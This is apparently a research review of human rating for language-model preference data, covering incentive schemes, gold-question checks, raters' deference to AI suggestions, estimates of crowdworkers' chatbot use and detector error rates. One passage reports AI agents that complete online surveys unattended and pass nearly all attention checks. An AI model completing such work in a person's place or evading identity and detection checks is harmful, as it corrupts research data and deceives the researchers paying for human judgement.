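Rewarding agreement has worked better on questions with right answers than the theory might suggest. For *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) recruited workers online to do content analysis, which means answering questions about the content of a source. The paper's slides list the 14 schemes they tried, including rewards and penalties for accuracy, rewards and penalties for agreement, competition for status, a personal appeal with a photograph, and reminders to do the right thing.

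Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Two schemes, a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers and Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, clearly did better, each adding almost half a correct answer. The social and psychological schemes had no measurable effect.

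Both successful schemes made workers think about how others would answer. This helps with factual questions, because other careful people will probably find the right answer, and the surest way to match them is to look for it too. With preference questions, though, it can lead raters to hide minority opinions. Shaw and colleagues counted correct answers, so their experiment couldn't have detected this problem.

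In *Enhancing reliability using peer consistency evaluation in human computation*, Huang and Fu (2013) compared scoring workers against each other with scoring them against known answers. Peer scoring produced results at least as good. Simply telling workers that their answers would become the standard for judging later workers also improved performance. A supplier could use that message in preference rating without an answer key, but a rater who expects her label to become a standard may choose the response she thinks is easiest to defend.

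Paying workers simply for agreeing with each other doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports tests of a rule called the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching a peer on an uncommon answer than on a common one. A worker who suspects that the popular answer is wrong therefore has less to lose by disagreeing with it. The rule raised accuracy by as much as 80%. As in the trials by Shaw and colleagues and by Huang and Fu, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell that the workers' answers had improved.

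Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, studied a problem closer to that of preference labels. They first asked questions, such as the result of a private coin flip, where they knew the honest distribution of answers for the group but not any one person's honest answer. The Bayesian truth serum made the answers more honest. It also changed the distribution of answers in a marketing survey, but nobody knew the honest distribution there, so they could not tell whether the new answers were truer. A supplier that used the method for preference labels would have the same difficulty.

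The laboratory test of peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with another player's, gave a more worrying result. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), people played a repeated online game in real time, in which each player privately saw a piece of information and reported it. Under peer prediction, players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information rather than settling on honest reporting. When payment didn't depend on other players' reports, most people told the truth consistently.

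This shows that real people can find the uninformative equilibria that theorists had warned about. It is weaker evidence that a supplier should replace peer scoring with flat pay. Players in the game got their information without effort, but raters have to read the responses to get theirs, and flat pay gives them no financial reason to do so. The players also had many rounds to learn each other's habits, which raters working separately may not have.

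### Paying raters who pass hidden checks

Only one of these trials offered a bonus to people comparing language model responses. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two responses in each of nine pairs. Most prompts were requests for help with something harmful, such as poaching endangered species. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic payment.

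For 45 of the raters, the checks were ordinary gold questions, which the researchers chose because a reward model was almost certain of the answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added that identified the question as a check and told them which response to select. The researchers then looked at accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Difference |
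|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that hidden gold questions separate careful raters from careless ones better than explicit instructions do. That is plausible, since a rater can follow an explicit instruction without judging either response. But the advantage in the table is about four points, or less than a third of one question per rater, and the groups were small. Someone guessing at random would also pass two checks a quarter of the time. The researchers recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions.

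The trial doesn't show that the bonus improved anyone's work, because both groups could earn it. The researchers also chose the seven other pairs for their clear answers, so the trial left out the close comparisons that make preference rating difficult. A supplier that picks gold questions that are easy for a reward model may also be picking ones that are easy for a chatbot, and a rater who pasted every pair into a chatbot would probably have passed.

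### Working from an AI's suggestion

Developers sometimes give raters a machine's answer to check, because checking looks quicker than starting from scratch. A rater who accepts such an answer isn't gaming, since the task invites her to consider it. But experiments with such answers show what can happen to labels when accepting a model's judgement takes less work than forming one's own.

In another part of the emissions trial, Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Half of the participants only had to say whether the AI's figure was right. The other half also had to type the correct figure whenever they said it was wrong. This second group rejected fewer figures, missing more real errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, but a regression that accounted for age, sex and other factors showed no difference.

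A supplier that monitored only accuracy would have missed this shift towards the answer that took less work. The same shift could happen in preference rating if one answer takes more effort than another. For example, if a project asks for a written justification only when a rater calls one response "much better", some raters may settle for "slightly better". The reward model would then be trained on data that understates how often responses differ greatly in quality.

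A week before the task, some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more favourable to AI accepted more of its errors and were less accurate than the sceptical ones. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no detectable difference to how people treated the next seven.

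Labelling what a conversation is about leaves more room for judgement than the emissions task, which had right answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy and housing. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, shown as plain text, as text that disclosed its AI origin, or as options already highlighted on the form.

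The suggestions didn't save time. People labelling the New York quotes took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though some of the difference came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. With the suggestions, they felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They adopted many of the suggested labels, which moved the results towards the model's own labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels as the standard for judging language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

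The check questions didn't detect the change. About 12% of people failed them, with no significant difference between those who had suggestions and those who didn't. Schroeder and colleagues had chosen questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group agreed, to test basic understanding. A rater can pass questions like these and still follow the model whenever a quote is ambiguous. Suppliers also choose gold questions with clear answers, so their checks could have the same weakness.

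How much a wrong AI misleads raters also depends on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares nine forms of AI assistance with no assistance on fact-checking. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and judgement together cut their odds of answering correctly by about 54%. A rater who would have been right half the time alone would then be right about 32% of the time. Showing only the AI's judgement and its confidence cut the odds by about 30%.

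The declines were not statistically significant for the judgement alone or for evidence without a judgement. The estimates were still negative, though, and the largest was nearly as big as the significant effect for judgement with confidence. These forms of help may therefore be safer, but the results don't show that they are harmless. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, which matters for raters who ask a chatbot to explain its answers.

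The newest and largest of these studies includes preference comparisons. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited from Prolific's pool of AI taskers. The tasks covered facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe plans. They also included 800 pairs of responses in which raters had to identify the one that the person in the original conversation had preferred. The researchers could score raters' answers against that person's preference, but this differs slightly from the usual task, in which raters report their own.

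Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason, in random order and without any sign of which one Sonnet favoured. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Three people in each group answered every question, and the researchers used the most common answer. They then checked how each group did on the questions that the model, working alone, had got right or wrong:

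| Form of help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

The first figure in each pair is for raters working alone. Raters with help did better where the model was already right but corrected about two-fifths fewer of its errors, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Using three raters didn't solve the problem, because a majority vote can only remove errthat the raters don't share.

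In some of the preference comparisons, Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another on the list was right. In these cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 16% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Perhaps they found its reasons persuasive, or perhaps the wrong answer appealed to people and to the model for the same reasons. Sonnet's help is responsible for the errors only if the first explanation is right.

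Shi and colleagues present these comparisons as observational. Their records don't establish that they assigned people to the groups at random, so the raters who worked alone may already have differed from the others. The people judging preferences also didn't see earlier parts of the conversations that were available when the original preferences were recorded.

The researchers found and corrected two mistakes in their comparisons before reporting the results above. Some questions had about seven unassisted answers but only three assisted ones, which made working alone look better because larger groups vote more accurately. On another dataset, their software had discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but less than 0.1% of the answers from the group using Gemini. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset.

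### Time limits and longer periods of work

Time limits have received less attention than bonuses. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had either enough time or too little, and could use a language model throughout, only early, only late or not at all. People with enough time were better at judging whether material was relevant and trustworthy, and what position it took.

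Access to the model did not make up for having less time. Among people who had enough time, those who could use the model throughout scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, while those who never had it scored 44%. The paper advises caution about this gap, which appeared on only one of the three measures. Raters also have to assess the reliability of what they read, so the main result supports the complaint that short timers lower quality. It doesn't show how much worse labels become when a supplier cuts a 30-minute limit to 15.

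Recorded working times don't answer that question either. In the emissions trial, total working time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but slower workers were more accurate once Beck and colleagues allowed for other differences between participants. A slow worker may be reading carefully, struggling with the task or taking a break, so a supplier would need to randomly assign workers different time limits to find out how time itself affects accuracy.

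Most of these experiments also ended within an hour, whereas a rater may spend months on one project. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that people under sustained psychological strain come to prefer responses that offer unconditional validation, and that this preference grows with their exposure to distressing content. If so, a careful rater's labels could drift even if the rater isn't gaming the system. The idea is untested, and the paper calls for direct evidence from raters or controlled annotation experiments.

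The financial stakes also differ. Participants in the emissions trial could gain at most £0.75 from the bonus. A rater who works 30 hours a week at $15 an hour, the median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, loses $450 a week if the supplier drops her. That threat might make her read more carefully than a crowdworker would, or make her more anxious to enter whatever she thinks the reviewer wants. These two reactions often lead to the same label when a question has a right answer, but they can lead to opposite labels on a preference question. No experiment has yet tested which reaction is more common.

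## How often crowdworkers use language models

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to measure how often workers on ordinary crowdwork sites choose to get answers from language models. The estimates range from 1% to more than 80%, partly because some researchers counted workers who had ever used a chatbot, while others counted tasks for which a chatbot had supplied an answer.

### Summarising medical abstracts

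The first estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 a summary to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They chose a task laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result was unlikely to be typical of all crowdwork.

Another advantage of the task was that workers in a 2019 experiment had summarised the same abstracts, which gave the researchers text that people had certainly written themselves. General-purpose detectors did badly on this material. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on the old human summaries and 320 new ones from ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the examples they had held back for testing.

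They then ran the detector on 46 new summaries. It flagged 21 (46%) when the threshold was 50% confidence and 15 (33%) when it was about 98%. The published estimate of 33–46% is the range between these two results. Because there were so few summaries, the confidence intervals are wider, stretching from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records, which the detector didn't use, give some support to the detector's results. Five workers typed their whole summary, and at the stricter setting the detector flagged none of them. The other 41 summaries contained pasted text, though some workers had only pasted phrases from the abstract. Thirteen of the 41 shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, so their pasted text probably came from a chatbot, and the detector flagged ten of these. Five typed summaries are too few to establish how often the detector wrongly flags honest workers.

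A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, which employed one of the new co-authors (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated language model use at 33–35%, depending on how they converted the detector's scores into a percentage. The detector flagged 55% of summaries whose writers had copied text during the task, and 9% of those whose writers had not.

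### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

The same researchers then tested ways to stop workers from using language models. They randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups, combining three kinds of request with three levels of difficulty. Some workers got no special request, some were asked to use their own words, and some were told not to use ChatGPT or other AI and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. To vary the difficulty, the researchers showed some workers the abstract as ordinary text, showed others an image of it, and prevented the rest from copying or pasting.

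Each cell below gives the detector's estimate of AI use, followed in brackets by the share of workers who admitted it afterwards.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% (15.8%) | 21.5% (10.4%) | 24.1% (4.9%) |
| Use your own words | 28.5% (13.2%) | 19.8% (6.6%) | 19.3% (3.6%) |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% (3.0%) | 15.9% (6.6%) | 15.8% (9.1%) |

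Combining an explicit instruction with either obstacle cut the detector's estimate of language model use by just over 40%. Each measure had a smaller effect on its own, but with about 80 workers per group, the differences between individual groups are uncertain. Across all groups, asking workers to use their own words had no detectable effect on the estimate.

The explicit instruction reduced workers' admissions of AI use much more than it reduced the detector's estimate. Among workers who faced no obstacle to using AI, admissions fell by four-fifths and the estimate by about an eighth. The researchers had told everyone that admitting AI use would not affect their pay, but workers who had just read about monitoring may not have believed it. A supplier that bans chatbots and then surveys its raters could therefore see a large drop in reported use even if actual use has changed little.

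The researchers also used a third measure, designed to catch only near-certain cases. It flagged workers who finished faster than they could have read and typed, or whose pasted text contained formatting from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of the 31 workers it flagged admitted using AI. Prolific uses this measure when it advises researchers that explicit instructions reduce AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. That is a fall of about a third, compared with an eighth on the detector's estimate. The confidence intervals around Prolific's two figures overlap heavily.

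The summaries that the detector attributed to a model kept 40% of the key terms from the abstract, compared with 31% for the others. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of shared wording, compared with 27% for the others. A reviewer who grades one summary at a time would notice their quality but not their similarity, and would probably give higher marks to the workers who used a model.

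Among summaries that the detector classed as human, those from workers explicitly told not to use language models kept 6.2% fewer key terms. The instruction might have made people less willing to use helpful tools, or the detector might have missed some AI-written summaries in the other groups, making those groups look better.

### Admissions and keystrokes

By 2024 researchers were also asking workers directly whether they used language models. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting to it wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. According to Zulkey (2024), *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, about a third said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Most of these people did so only sometimes, and fewer than 10%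 of all participants did so very frequently.

The most common reason workers gave for using AI was to get help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they used it when instructions were unclear. The figure of a third includes people who weren't gaming anything, because someone who forms her own opinion and asks a chatbot to tidy the wording has still supplied her judgement. It also includes workers who had used a model once among hundreds of surveys.

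In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July 2025. Their program flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether that person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted something they hadn't typed, even though the studies included measures to deter AI use.

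This method identifies text that came from somewhere else, but not its source. Asher and colleagues described the 9% as AI-assisted in the preprint, but the published version allows for other kinds of outsourced answers. Copying from websites is common enough to matter. *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis* describes four surveys in which 837 of 3,771 participants gave answers that were at least half copied from online sources. Figures that count all copying or pasting are higher. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted, some of them for innocent reasons.

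The participants whom Asher and colleagues identified outperformed the others on the studies' tasks by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. They may have used a chatbot for the difficult parts and clicked through the rating scales without much thought. If raters did the same, a project that asked for a label and a written justification could receive a careless label with an excellent justification.

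How often crowdworkers use AI can depend heavily on the site. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied text out of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%), although both groups had approval rates above 98% on their sites.

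Four people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 19%. The figure for Mechanical Turk is high enough that sampling error hardly matters, but it may not represent 41 separate people. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that some accounts were coordinated.

Xu and Malkin also tested three changes. On Prolific, the number of participants flagged fell from 4 in 50 to 1 in 50 when the survey was twice as long, and to none when participants were asked to promise not to use AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which also removed their best means of detection. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Useless responses, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, replaced some of the copying and made up 29%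 of all responses.

The participants flagged as AI users were less likely than the others to pass a reading comprehension question (67% against 91%). But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore largely between two sites, and it can't show whether people who use chatbots read less carefully than other workers on the same site.

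### Matching chat histories to finished work

All these methods infer AI use from text, typing or admissions. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues looked at workers' conversations with ChatGPT. The 408 Prolific workers in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories for an earlier study. They then donated their Prolific records, which listed when they started and finished each task.

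The researchers looked for messages that a worker had sent to ChatGPT during a task. They found such messages for 12,564 of 712,930 submissions, which dated from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read these exchanges and judged that ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer to the study in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% of the total. One of the researchers checked 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. Even if all of the 12,564 had involved a conversation about the task, the rate would have been only 1.8%.

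Occasional use was common. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of theirs. The heaviest-using 5%, or 21 people, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Excluding them lowers the share of all submissions that were assisted from 1.0% to 0.4%. Workers usually seemed to consult ChatGPT about particular questions, since two-fifths of the assisted submissions involved only a single exchange.

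Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones. In 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision, the chat contained the study's instruction not to use AI, and researchers paid for all 60. Researchers approved nearly everything, so approval doesn't necessarily mean that anyone examined the answers. Still, workers who broke the rules had little reason to expect to lose pay.

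Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. Of the 504 asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. The rest answered through a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Each person saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true. Adding a statement about AI use to a list raises the average count by the share of people for whom it is true. The resulting estimate was 14%, which was not significantly different from the direct answer.

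Both figures look low compared with the chat histories. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of them had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, then at least 43% of all the surveyed workers would have done so. The donors may have had more opportunities, because they averaged about 1,700 submissions each, and some people may have forgotten a single message sent years earlier. Still, the comparison suggests that anonymity alone doesn't produce accurate self-reports.

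The 1% estimate may be too high or too low. Choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised it, but relying on ChatGPT alone probably lowered it, because 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers could not see those conversations. Sehgal and colleagues also could not confirm that workers had entered what ChatGPT suggested.

### Automated respondents

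A worker who asks a chatbot about a question still opens the survey, reads at least some of it and enters the answers. An AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, can do all of this for the worker. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from a more ambitious fraud, in which agents maintain accounts and complete surveys on a managed site without human involvement. Such an agent would need a believable account history and would have to get past the site's identity and device checks.

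*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. The experiments measured what such a program could do, and Westwood acknowledged that nobody had a precise measure of how common the problem was. Rothschild and colleagues replied that the experiments didn't show whether the program could remain for long on a site that tracks its members.

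In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were poor, whereas real AI agents did well on the same survey, so the researchers suspected that older scripted bots had produced them. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has cited the results as evidence that the threat from AI agents is for now "more hypothetical than empirical".

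Prolific has a financial interest in that conclusion, since it sells access to human participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the company funded the study, employs two of its authors and had taken advice from a third. Prolific also built the detection tool. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that outsiders couldn't verify the results because Prolific had not given them access to the tool.

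In its own test, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people tested, the false alarm rate could still be up to about 2.4%, so some or all of the detections behind rates of 1% or less could have been mistakes. The test also can't show how well the tool would recognise agents it had never encountered, particularly ones designed to avoid detection.

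An independent group found far more signs of automation. In their preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) reported that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The two studies used different tests and may have selected participants differently. Gordon told Retraction Watch that his study used people with high approval ratings. The in-person failure rate might also be too low a baseline for online work, where honest participants may be less attentive.

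A response that fails a test for automation may still involve a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who traced apparent bots to people in other countries who knew little English. Ordinary participants may also use agents, and Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe people who deploy them to earn a few dollars from surveys. A rater who did this for a data supplier would also be paid without giving a judgement, but detecting it would require different checks from those for someone who occasionally consults a chatbot.

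### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for people who use a chatbot look less contradictory beside the task and the quantity that each group of researchers measured.

| Source | Data collected | Site and task | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | Text detector | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | Text detector | 33–35% of summaries |
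| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | By 2024 | Prolific, open-ended questions | Admissions | About a third of workers |
| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Prolific, three studies | Keystrokes | About 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Both sites, one survey | Pasting and admissions | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific, all studies | Conversations during tasks | 1% of submissions, 68% of workers |
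| Sehgal and colleagues, survey | July 2026 | Prolific, any study | Admissions | 11–14% of workers |

The task probably explains most of the variation within Prolific. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, and a worker can paste the whole thing into a chatbot. Many other studies ask questions that workers can answer as quickly as they could put them to a chatbot. The estimates of a third of summaries and 1% of all submissions can therefore both be accurate.

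Xu and Malkin's comparison provides the best evidence about platforms because they used the same survey, approval threshold and method on both. A researcher who removes suspicious accounts before counting will find less AI use than one who counts everybody, and Rothschild and colleagues criticise some published rates on these grounds. Instructions have a smaller effect in the trials, and the 9% that Asher and colleagues found was the rate with deterrents in place.

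Each method also misses a different group of users. Text detectors miss people who edit the output heavily, keystroke records miss people who retype it, and surveys miss people who won't admit to using a model. Chat histories miss people who use a service whose records the researchers don't have.

When a study was done seems to matter less than the spread of chatbots would suggest. Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in use over more than three years. Reported use was lower in the later of the two surveys, at 11–14% of workers in 2026 compared with a third in 2024, though one survey was specifically about open-ended questions and the other about any study. The accuracy of detectors may change faster, since a detector trained on one generation of chatbots may not recognise text from the next.

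### What a detector's mistakes do

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate how many workers use AI and still be too inaccurate to accuse any one of them. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 workers use a language model. A detector catches 80% of those who do and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a model | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Did not use a model | 45 | 855 | 900 |
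| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 125 workers, of whom 45, or 36%, did not use a model. This share is high because the 5% error rate applies to non-users, who outnumber users nine to one. The share would rise to 86% if only 1% of workers used a model, and fall to about 13% if 30% did.

The same errors do much less harm to an estimate of the total. The flagged share is a mixture of correct detections and false alarms, so anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

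$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.125 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

This gives the correct figure of 10% but doesn't identify which of the 125 accused workers are innocent. Veselovsky and colleagues used a similar correction in their follow-up, which raised the estimate from 33.3% to 35.4% because the detector had made very few false alarms on their training data.

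The estimate is accurate only if the detector's error rates hold for the new workers. In the example, if the false alarm rate were really 10%, the same 125 accusations would imply that only 3.6% of workers used a model. Veselovsky and colleagues' detector flagged 9% of summaries from workers who hadn't copied anything, which may be a sign of this problem. If all of those were false alarms and the detector caught 97% of real cases, the corrected estimate would be about 28%, not 35%. But some of those workers may have retyped a chatbot's answer, in which case the true figure would be between 28% and 35%.

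The same correction applies to the automation tests by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues. On the platform where 6% failed, a false alarm rate of 2.4% would mean that about 3.7% of respondents were automated, or more if the tests missed some agents. A site that banned everyone who failed would still remove many real people.

### Labels leave no text to examine

Nearly all of this evidence concerns research participants, and most of it concerns what they wrote. If a rater shows a chatbot two responses and clicks the one it picks, she writes nothing for a text detector to analyze and pastes nothing into the task that a rule could flag. Her browser might record her copying the responses, but she can avoid that by taking a screenshot. If the project requires a written justification, a detector can check it, but she may have chosen the label herself and used the chatbot only to explain it.

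Researchers' impressions have the same limitation. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen model-generated ones, which they recognized mostly by the writing style. Labels can be checked without text by comparing them with a chatbot's own answers, as in the payment rule that conditions on a model's verdicts. But the test of that method used simulated cheaters, so it couldn't estimate how many real ones there are.

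The chat histories come closest to measuring copied labels. Choices, ratings and other answers in a fixed format appeared in 52.6% of the assisted submissions, or about one in 190 of all submissions. Researchers approved 99.7% of them for payment. Sehgal and colleagues note that Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers screens only open-ended questions, so it wouldn't have checked these answers. But they grouped evaluation and annotation with attitudes and personal questions, and reported no separate rate for labelling work.

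The rate among raters could be higher than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, which data suppliers often offer. But raters often have more income at stake than survey participants, which may deter them from using it. No published study seems to have matched raters' chat histories with their preference labels, a comparison that would show which effect is stronger.

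Even a reliable average would be a poor guide to AI use in a particular dataset if that use is as concentrated among raters as it is on Prolific. Suppose that one rater in 20 is a heavy user and a supplier recruits 40 raters at random. The team has a 13% chance of containing no heavy users and a 14% chance of containing four or more.

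## Signs of shortcuts in preference datasets

When a rater only clicks A or B, her choices are the main evidence of how she worked. A single choice reveals very little, but over thousands an auditor can see whether she favours the longer response, the one shown first or the one that sounds more confident. A shortcut rule would produce any of these habits, but so would a careful rater's taste or instructions to reward detail.

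### Length, layout and position

The simplest test for length is to count how often the longer response won. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this for three datasets:

| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Longer response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters comparing answers to questions | 55.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site | 59.6% |
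| RLCD | No raters; a language model wrote one response to be better and one to be worse | 63.1% |

Raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT's roughly 19,600 comparisons, which is too far from half to be chance. How much of this could be laziness depends on how often careful raters prefer the longer answer. If they choose it half the time, about 11% of the labels could come from people who always choose it. If they choose it only 45% of the time, that share rises to 19%. If they choose it 55.7% of the time, laziness isn't needed to explain the result.

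The other two datasets make laziness a less obvious explanation. People who upvote technical answers aren't paid by the vote, yet they favoured length more than WebGPT's raters did. RLCD has the largest length imbalance, though it has no raters. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative.

Even a small imbalance can matter in training. A reward model trained on the WebGPT labels gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues also found that the longer response had won in most of the pairs that were easy for the reward models. In most of the pairs that the models got confidently wrong, the shorter response had won. An auditor could use the same method to find pairs worth rereading.

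Length is difficult to separate from layout and tone, because long responses tend to contain more lists and headings. One solution is to estimate the effects together, with an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_2\,\Delta_{\text{lists}} + \beta_3\,\Delta_{\text{confidence}}$$

Here A is the response shown first, and each $\Delta$ is the amount of a feature in A minus the amount in B. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the preference for length between responses that are equally confident and have the same number of lists. It still includes any tendency for longer responses to be better, unless the auditor adds expert grades of the responses to the formula.

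The constant $\beta_0$ measures the advantage of being shown first, if the software shuffled the order. A rater with no position habit should choose the first response about half the time, but if 1,000 such raters each make 100 comparisons, about 28 of them will choose it at least 60 times by chance. Careful raters may also lean towards the first response when the two are nearly equal, because they read the second with the first in mind. A rater who still favours the first when the second is plainly better is probably not reading both.

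### Confident tone and missed errors

To find out whether a confident tone conceals mistakes, an auditor needs someone to check the facts independently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did the checking themselves. They instructed five language models to answer in different styles, including a cautious one and an authoritative one, and asked people on Prolific to mark the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers then marked a sample of 300. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out answers in which the model refused to respond:

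| Style | Marked wrong by raters | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked about half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, and about a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers' percentages come from only 50 to 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and describe their marks as not strictly unbiased. These problems don't easily explain such a large gap between the raters and the researchers. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the raters' marks. They used the most common answer, which discarded an error that only one rater in four had spotted.

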